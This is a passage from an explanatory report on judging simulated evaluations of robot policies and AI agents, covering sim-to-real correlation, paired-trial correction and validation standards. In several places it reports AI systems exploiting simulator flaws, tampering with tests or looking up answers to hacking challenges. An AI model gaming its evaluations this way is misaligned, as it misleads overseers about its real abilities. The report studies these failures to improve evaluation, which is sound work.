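The gap between simulation and reality also depends on the task. On RoboDojo, the policies lost the most progress in reality when they had to hang mugs, insert tubes or sort objects. On average, they did slightly better in reality than in the simulator at filling a pen holder, which allows more error. Yet in the simulator, the policies scored highest on tasks requiring precision, the kind of skill that transferred worst.

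Video simulators have the same weakness. Jeon and colleagues say that theirs has trouble keeping objects consistent during long contact, and Choromanski and colleagues show a video in which an object appears from nowhere beside the gripper. The Veo tests consisted of picking up and placing objects in eight-second runs, so their good results are weak evidence about threading a cable or tightening a screw.

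Scoring can hide some of these faults. If an object vanishes from the generated video, pass-or-fail scoring counts the failure against the policy. Jeon and colleagues instructed their judge to look for such errors and give credit for progress made before them. The Spearman correlation was 0.970 with this method and 0.922 with pass-or-fail scoring. The correction is sensible, but it makes the score a less direct measure of whether the robot finished the job, which is what a user wants to know.

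### Comparing simulators on the same policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) removes some of these differences by testing the same five policies in three physics simulators and on a real arm. The study changed the lighting, layout, instruction wording or object, and measured how well each simulator predicted the policies' ranking on the real arm after each kind of change. The average Spearman correlations were 0.400 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM.

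The correlations varied widely around their averages. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed but had a correlation of 0 with it when the scene's appearance changed. With only five policies, a random ranking reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine, so the order of the three simulators is uncertain. The study's most useful finding may be about what makes policies fail. On the real robot arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by layout changes. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt performance most.

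The results also depend on whether the policies are first trained in the simulator. A policy trained only on real camera images may do badly in a simulator just because the images look unfamiliar. Giving each policy ten simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's average correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. But the study compared several amounts of this training on the same five policies, so the best figure benefits from selection, as Habitat's did.

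Comparisons between rival simulators can depend on whether the policies practice in them before being tested. Ranawaka and colleagues found that, without such practice, the average correlation between simulated and real results was more than 0.59 lower for PolaRiS, an earlier system, than for their own simulator. PolaRiS does better when policies first practice briefly on its simulated data. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to test a policy without changing it, but it doesn't show how PolaRiS performs when used as its developers intended.

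Even when simulated and real rankings agree, the simulated scores can be too high or too low. The Veo simulator's scores were too low, while those from both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* were too high. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, but policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation on three of them.

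A simulator can reveal real dangers even if its scores are inaccurate. Choromanski and colleagues tested a policy in simulated scenes that they had edited to include hazards. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so despite the scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. These findings didn't depend on a correlation between simulated and real results, because the team checked each one directly.

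### When a new policy trains in the simulator

All these correlations were measured on existing policies and may not hold for a new one. Suppose a developer trains a fifth policy, E, in Simulator 1 from the made-up table until it learns to exploit a flaw in the simulator. E scores 1.00 there and 0.10 in reality. Adding E lowers the SRCC from 0.99 to 0.08 and raises the MMRV from 0 to 0.34. An evaluator who relied on the old correlation would choose E, which performs worst of the five in reality.

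The recent studies mostly avoid this problem because many of their policies learned from recordings of people operating real robots, and so could not learn to exploit the simulator's errors. A correlation of 0.989 across such policies is good evidence about similar policies, but not about one trained over millions of simulator runs to raise its score. Liu, Shen and colleagues had a related concern that developers might tune their models to RoboDojo, so they used only entries from a leaderboard frozen on 3 July 2026.

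In a mild real example, Ranawaka and colleagues took a version of π0.5 already trained for their robot arm and trained it further on demonstrations generated in their simulator. On the 13 tasks it practised, its success rate rose from 30% to 61% in simulation and from 28% to 46% in reality. The training helped, but the simulator's overstatement grew from 2 percentage points to 15. On seven tasks it had not practised, the overstatement fell from 11 points to 7, so the growth seems to have come from fitting the practised tasks too closely. This policy only learned to copy demonstrations, whereas training that directly rewards a higher score can increase the overstatement much more, as it did for the Doom controllers.

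More practice in REALM had a similar effect. With 20 demonstrations per task instead of ten, the policies' pattern of failures matched reality less closely than it had with no practice. Checking only the ranking would have missed this, because the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well. *A Practical Recipe* suggests that the policies had memorised the simulated tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction.

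Li and colleagues argue that tests of robot programs must be "reliable enough to trust under search", meaning that they must still work when an AI system tries many solutions and keeps those that pass. Measuring the correlation between simulated and real results once can't show that a test meets this standard. Developers would need to run new paired trials, in simulation and in the real world, after each substantial round of training, and include the policy trained most heavily in the simulator.

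## How to discount a simulated result

A correlation describes a simulator's record over several policies, but someone deciding whether to install one robot, or whether to worry about one model, usually has a single score and needs to know how far to trust it. Three checks can correct that score, and it makes sense to start with the one that needs the fewest resources. Reading logs takes staff time, rerunning a simulation takes computing time, and real trials require staff, equipment and sometimes physical risk.

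### Read the winning runs

An evaluator should first check how the system won by reading the records of its winning runs for signs of tampering or exploits. If there are too many records to read, the evaluator can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the share of wins that involved either. If a share p of the wins relied on tampering or an exploit, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen records is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 60 randomly chosen wins are all clean, the share of bad ones is probably below 5%.

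An evaluator can count wins that rely on an exploit as failures or drop those runs, and the two methods give different success rates. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed and 15 of those wins rely on an exploit. Counting the 15 as failures gives 45%. Dropping them gives 45 out of 85, or 53%, which assumes that the system would have done as well in those runs as in the others. The success rate without exploits could be anywhere from 45% to 60%, because a system that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task properly. In the audit of hacking challenges, the models' pass rate without exploits rose by about ten points when they were instructed to work legitimately. It is better to close the loophole and run the test again, and to count exploits as failures only when that isn't possible.

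Reading the runs can also show that the scorer accepts less than the job requires. Tests of robot grasping often report success above 95% without checking which part of the object the robot grasped. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) required the correct part, and the best of seven policies succeeded 80% of the time. The two figures come from different tests, so the 15-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the stricter rule.

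The team then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction, for example from grasping a bottle's cap to grasping its body. All five policies in this test scored 0% on the new instruction. They had been trained on 100 demonstrations per task and had apparently learned what to do in a familiar scene, and the original score gave no way to distinguish that from understanding the instruction.

### Restore what the simulator left out

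The next step is to add the missing constraints back one at a time, such as sensor noise, a delay between command and movement, collisions that stop the robot, or defenders who can lock an intruder out. After each change, the evaluator runs the same policy from the same starting conditions and records how far the score falls. Simulation makes it practical to do enough runs for a precise estimate. At a success rate of 80%, 1,000 runs have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The baseline needs new runs too, because the score that made a policy stand out probably included some luck.

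Success rates can fall by very different amounts, depending on the policy and on what changes in the test conditions. On one of the grasping tasks that Xu and colleagues tested, a severe change in lighting cut the best policy's success from 80% to 15%, while a change of camera viewpoint cut it to 55%. On another task, two policies scored 85% and 79% in normal conditions. Under the severe lighting, one still scored 83% and the other scored 11%.

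Testing constraints separately can miss how they combine. For example, a drone might finish 80% of its simulated races, but only 75% with camera noise added and 75% with a delay added. Summing the two falls would predict 70% with both, but the actual rate might be 40%, because the delay leaves the drone no time to correct the errors that the noise causes. Falls can also overlap. If two changes block the same exploit and each lowers the score by 20 points, together they still lower it by only 20. The evaluator therefore needs a final set of runs with all the constraints restored at once, and should use the score from those runs. The separate falls help to explain that score.

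If a fixed policy's score falls when a missing constraint is added, the drop measures how much that policy relied on the constraint being absent. It doesn't show what an AI system could learn with the constraint in place. Falco had never encountered sensor noise and might have done very badly with it, while an agent trained with noise might have lost little. After retraining under tighter limits, AlphaStar still reached StarCraft's top league. A buyer who wants to install the existing policy needs to know the drop, but a forecaster who wants to know what the method can achieve needs the score of an agent trained under the constraint.

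A real-world constraint restored to a simulation is still a model and may be wrong, as the motion noise in Habitat probably was. Evaluators can reduce this risk by measuring the constraint on real hardware, such as a sensor's errors or a motor's delay. If they can't measure it, they can run the test at the lowest and highest plausible values and report both scores.

### Correct the score with paired trials

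Restoring constraints deals only with the gaps that someone has thought of. To catch the others, evaluators have to test the system in reality, and the difficulty is how many trials they need. With n real trials and a true success rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest when the success rate, p, is 50%, and getting it down to ten points then takes about 100 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hand research, gives the same number. Most robotics studies run far fewer. The review notes that with 20 trials per policy, a policy that leads by 18 points still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one. It also quotes a robotics team, the TRI LBM Team, as warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". That team runs 50 real trials and 200 simulated ones for each policy, task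 and condition, without telling the staff which policy is running.

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a few trusted measurements to correct a large number of cheap predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots in a system called SureSim. Each simulated run counts as a prediction of what the real robot would do in the same situation. The estimate is

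mean simulated score + mean of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. The evaluator then picks another 50 situations at random and runs the policy in each of them twice, once in simulation and once in reality. Simulation succeeds 39 times (78%) and reality 26 times (52%). The average difference is −26 points, so the estimate is

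80% + (52% − 78%) = 54%.

The precision of this estimate depends on how many of the successes occurred on the same trials. The totals of 39 and 26 don't determine that number.

| Outcome of the 50 paired trials | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 26 | 24 |
| Success only in simulation | 13 | 15 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 2 |
| Failure in both | 11 | 9 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 6.3 points | 7.5 points |

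In case 1, the difference between real and simulated scores is −1 in 13 trials and 0 in the other 37. Its variance is 0.26 − 0.26² ≈ 0.192. The variance of the 1,000 simulated scores is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is therefore

√(0.192 / 50 + 0.16 / 1000) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points. The 50 real trials alone would give √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50) ≈ 0.071, or 7.1 points. An evaluator without a simulator would need about 62 real trials to reach 6.3, so the simulator has saved 12 of them. The 95% range for the real success rate runs from about 42% to 66%. Treating the 1,000 simulated runs as if they were real would have given a range from about 78% to 82%, which is much narrower and wrong.

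In case 2, simulation and reality disagree in 17 trials, and the variance of the difference rises to 0.34 − 0.26² ≈ 0.272. The standard error becomes 7.5 points, worse than with the real trials alone, so the simulator adds nothing. The simulator overstates the policy's success by 26 points in both cases. A constant overstatement is easy to subtract, but the method also depends on the simulator predicting which trials will succeed, and a simulator that overstates erratically does this poorly.

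Put generally, the variance of the difference is

σᵣ² + σₛ² − 2ρσᵣσₛ,

where σᵣ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ is their correlation across trials. With plenty of simulated runs, the simulator helps when this is smaller than σᵣ², which means when ρ is greater than σₛ / (2σᵣ). In the example that threshold is about 0.41. The correlation is 0.55 in case 1 and 0.36 in case 2. This is a correlation across trials of one policy, so it can be low even for a simulator with a high SRCC, which compares average scores across policies.

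Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed a version that can give the simulator partial weight:

mean real score + λ × (mean simulated score in the 1,000 runs − mean simulated score in the pairs).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulator. The best weight for case 2 is about 0.41, which lowers the standard error to about 6.6 points. So even that simulator is somewhat useful if the evaluator doesn't rely on it fully.

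*PPI++* says that its ranges always improve on those from real data alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this holds only for large samples. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few real trials, so for normally distributed scores the ranges improve only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Pass-or-fail results aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are rough guides, but the correlation in case 2 is well above both. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same trials to choose the weight and calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small, so the figure of 6.6 is probably a little optimistic.

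The method remains valid however bad the simulator is, because predictions are "never treated as ground truth" (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). But a bad choice of real trials can still bias the result. If the staff test the real robot on only the 50 tidiest tables, the correction may be wrong for messier ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a way to choose the most informative trials, up to a limit of 100, by varying the camera position, table height and object position. This can make better use of scarce robot time, but the formula above assumes that trials are chosen at random, so an evaluator can't put these results straight into it.

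### How much real testing this saves

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added simulated objects from an existing library. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence range narrowed from 18.7 points to 16. The paper reports that SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials for this policy than testing with real trials alone, and 20–25% fewer overall.

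The saving depended heavily on the choice of test conditions. For a second policy, π0, Badithela and colleagues placed objects at four starting positions, and the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.59. When they dropped one position, which was hard for the policy both in simulation and in reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. Most of the agreement had come from the simulator correctly reproducing that one position was harder than the rest.

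The team had also adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize the policy's simulated score. This would be a serious flaw in a raw score, but here the paired trials measured whatever bias it introduced. A greater concern is that the method's guarantee assumes the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones, and the team could only filter the object library for similar items.

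Xu and colleagues report a larger benefit. In three sets of 20 real trials, the success rate of one policy, π0.5, ranged from 55% to 75%. Correcting the three estimates with simulated runs reduced their standard deviation from 11.5 points to 2.6 and moved the 55% estimate to 66%, close to the 65% found in a larger set of real trials. But the simulated and real results differed in 19 of the 60 pairs. At that rate of disagreement, the plain method should have a standard error of about 12 points for each set of 20, slightly worse than the real trials alone. Much of the close agreement between the three corrected estimates is therefore probably luck.

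Changing how trials are scored can save more real trials than adding a simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites work on comparing policies in which grading partial progress, instead of recording only success or failure, cut the number of real trials needed by about 45%. In one comparison, 18 graded trials were enough to establish a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials.

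Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators in another way. Their method starts with a bank of simulators that have different settings. Before each real trial, the bank predicts the score, and the method bets that the result will fall on the same side of its running estimate as the prediction does. The size of the bet is

b = c × |m − τ| / v, up to a maximum of 1,

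where m is the predicted score, τ the running estimate, v the predicted variance and c a setting for caution. The final estimate is an average of the real results, each weighted by its bet. Simulators that predict well gain more influence over later bets.

The method also keeps an imaginary balance that grows when bets succeed. If the simulators had no predictive value, the balance would have at most a 5% chance of finishing at 20 or more times its starting value. A growing balance is therefore evidence that the simulators have some predictive value, but Mahboob and colleagues warn that it doesn't give the probability that the estimate is better than a plain average.

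A test of this method used a robot arm that had to move a bucket 102 millimetres. The "simulators" were probability distributions and contained no model of a robot. Over 30 real trials, most of the banks of simulators gave a smaller error than a plain average, but a deliberately skewed bank didn't help. The evidence is weaker than the 90 test sequences suggest, because they were overlapping stretches of the same 119 real trials, which contain only three separate sequences of 30.

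The betting formula suggests that a skewed bank fails because bets shrink as the running estimate approaches the prediction, which tends to keep the estimate near the prediction even when the prediction is wrong. Prediction-powered inference removes a constant bias, whereas betting tolerates it. Betting is worth considering when no simulator matches the robot, but paired correction is safer when one does.

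### When no real trial is possible

Nobody can run 50 paired trials of an air battle or of an attack on a working power grid. The US Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) describes what the department's weapons testers can do instead. They can compare the simulation with a more detailed one, test how sensitive the result is to each assumption, or ask experts to review it. They can also break the simulation into parts and check the parts and the connections between them against whatever real data exist.

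For air combat, test flights can check the model of the aircraft, and engineers can measure a sensor's errors by having it track a friendly jet, as they could with the X-62A's infrared pod. For cyberattacks, an agent can attack a copy of a company's network, defended by the company's own alarms and security staff, without putting the original at risk. These tests don't show how a real enemy would behave, though records of past battles or break-ins may help a little.

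Results for separate parts of a task don't combine into a single reliable number. Suppose tests show that an aircraft finds its target 90% of the time, reaches a firing position 80% of the time and hits 70% of the time. The share of attempts that succeed at all three could be anywhere from 40%, if the failures never coincide, to 70%, if they overlap as much as possible. Multiplying the three rates gives 50%, but that assumes the failures are unrelated, and an enemy who turns hard is likely to cause all three.

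Where an important quantity is unknown, the evaluator can show how the result depends on it. For a 32-step attack that succeeds in 30% of undefended runs, the success rate falls to about 16% if the risk of detection is 2% per step, and to about 1% if the risk is 10%. Another thousand undefended runs would make the 30% more precise but would not narrow the range from 1% to 16%. DoD requires its testers to report both kinds of uncertainty, and accepts rough estimates where real data are missing. It also says that a lack of real data may rule out using the simulation for some purposes.

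### What validation standards ask for

Engineers faced this problem long before it arose with AI agents. NASA's guidance on simulations grew out of the investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, according to the handbook's description on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. The current standard, NASA-STD-7009B (NASA, 2024), requires a record of what a simulation is for and which decision it will inform. The simulation's developers must also record its limits, known defects and permitted uses, along with their assumptions, the reasons for them and their likely consequences.

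A central idea in the standard is the domain of validation, the range of inputs for which the simulation's results closely match those of a trusted source. The source may be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulation, and the evaluator should say which. Under this approach, the AlphaDogfight simulator's accurate flight model would support claims about flying but not about gunnery.

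DoD likewise approves a simulation only for a stated use. Its testers must describe the conditions they will not vary and any factors missing from the simulation that could significantly affect the result. They may not validate a simulation with the data they used to build or tune it. Habitat's improved SRCC of 0.844 would not count as validation under that rule, because the researchers chose the simulator's settings using the same nine policies. Every report must include the simulation's uncertainty, assumptions, capabilities and limitations, and the real data used to check it.

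None of this gives a standard percentage to take off a score. NASA's standard grades credibility from 0 to 4, as the engineering software company ESRD explains. Those grades describe the quality of the evidence, so a grade of 2 doesn't mean that real performance will be half the simulated score.

Applying the same discount to every simulated score would also have been badly wrong in cases where the real result is known. Halving the two Habitat policies' simulated scores of 0.69 and 0.37 would give about 0.35 and 0.19. Their real scores were 0.44 and 0.53, so halving would understate both and still rank the wrong policy first. A fixed discount would also leave policies that exploit simulator faults ahead of those that don't. A policy that scores 100% through a fault would still have 50% after halving, while one that scores 80% without it would have 40%.

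Engineers do sometimes apply correction factors. NASA's standard, for example, defines a "model uncertainty factor", an adjustment based on past experience rather than data. This is reasonable for a simulation with a long record on similar systems, though according to the standard the factor is likely to have a range of its own. An AI laboratory could make a similar adjustment if its last dozen policies had all scored 10 to 25 points too high in the same simulator. The adjustment would be temporary, for use until the paired trials were done, and it would no longer be justified if the laboratory changed how it trained the next policy.

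### Claims of usefulness and warnings of danger

How much evidence a simulated result needs depends on how it will be used. A hospital buying a delivery robot needs to know how often the robot will succeed in that hospital, so the seller should provide paired trials or something close to them, not just simulator results. A government assessing a hacking model is more concerned with whether the model can succeed at all, because an attacker may need only one success and can often try again.

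The consequences of being wrong also differ between a warning and a purchase. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a $20 loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5%. Evidence much too weak to justify a purchase can therefore justify a warning. The winning runs still need checking, because a model that looked up the answers to a hacking test hasn't shown that it can break into anything, though how it got the answers may be a different kind of warning.

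A simulated success is a lower bound on what a system can do in the real world if the system did the task without exploits or tampering, the parts that matter were real or accurately modelled, and the tested conditions exist outside the test. AISI reported its finding on Claude Mythos Preview as a lower bound, saying that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended networks from the inside. Such networks are common. Against a company with alert defenders, the model may succeed less often than it did in the test.

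A simulated score is an upper limit on real performance when every important difference between the simulation and reality favours the AI and the evaluators have got the best possible performance out of it. For example, if a well-equipped agent can't get through a network with no defenders, adding defenders won't help it. Both conditions are hard to confirm in practice. Small samples add to the uncertainty, because a system that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. An attacker with that rate who made ten independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

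Many simulated scores are neither an upper nor a lower bound on real performance, because some gaps between the simulation and reality help the AI and others hold it back. Leaving defenders out of a hacking test makes it easier, but limiting how long the model can work makes it harder. A robot simulator may make the task easier by leaving out sensor noise and harder by rendering images unlike those the policy was trained on. Without paired trials in simulation and the real world, nobody can tell which effect is larger, so an evaluator should say that the real score could be higher or lower.

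### The danger of discounting too much

It is also a mistake to dismiss every simulated success as an illusion, partly because tests often understate what a model can do. Poor instructions or an awkward harness can hide an ability, as an unsuitable map format did with Claude 4.5's route planning. A small token budget can do the same. AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens on its easier hacking challenges, 50 million on its harder ones and 100 million on its simulated networks. Mythos Preview was still improving on the networks at 100 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 2.5 million would have missed much of what it could do.

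A simulated result can also go out of date before anyone acts on it. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Mythos Preview failed on the industrial range, Cooling Tower, but *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it about a month later. The earlier failure would therefore have been a poor guide to the maximum capability.

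Discounts also compound. If four cautious reviewers in turn each take 30% off a score of 80%, it falls to 19%, even if all four were worried about the same flaw. Reviewers should tie each reduction to a specific gap, give its measured or estimated effect, and start from a score that already includes the earlier corrections. They should also check failed runs as carefully as winning ones, since a broken tool or a scorer that rejects valid answers can make a capable system look weak.

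### A model statement

A short statement can give readers what they need to judge a simulated result. Here is one for an imaginary robot arm, using the numbers from case 1:

> The team tested version 4 of the policy to help a warehouse decide whether the arm can pack boxes with a worker standing by. In the original simulator, the policy put the named object into the box in 91% of runs. The team reviewed 60 randomly chosen successes and found that some relied on pushing objects through the side of the box. After the team fixed that fault and added the camera noise and motor delay measured on the real arm, the policy succeeded in 80% of 1,000 new simulated runs. In 50 further layouts chosen at random, it succeeded 39 times in simulation and 26 times on the real arm. The estimated real success rate is 54%, with a 95% range of 42% to 66%, which is too low for the arm to work alone. The tests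 used only rigid objects under indoor lighting, so the estimate does not cover soft objects or direct sunlight. In 12 simulated runs, the arm swung a heavy object outside its marked area. The team has not seen this on the real arm but advises keeping people out of reach until it has tested for this. These results apply only to version 4, and any further training will require new paired trials.
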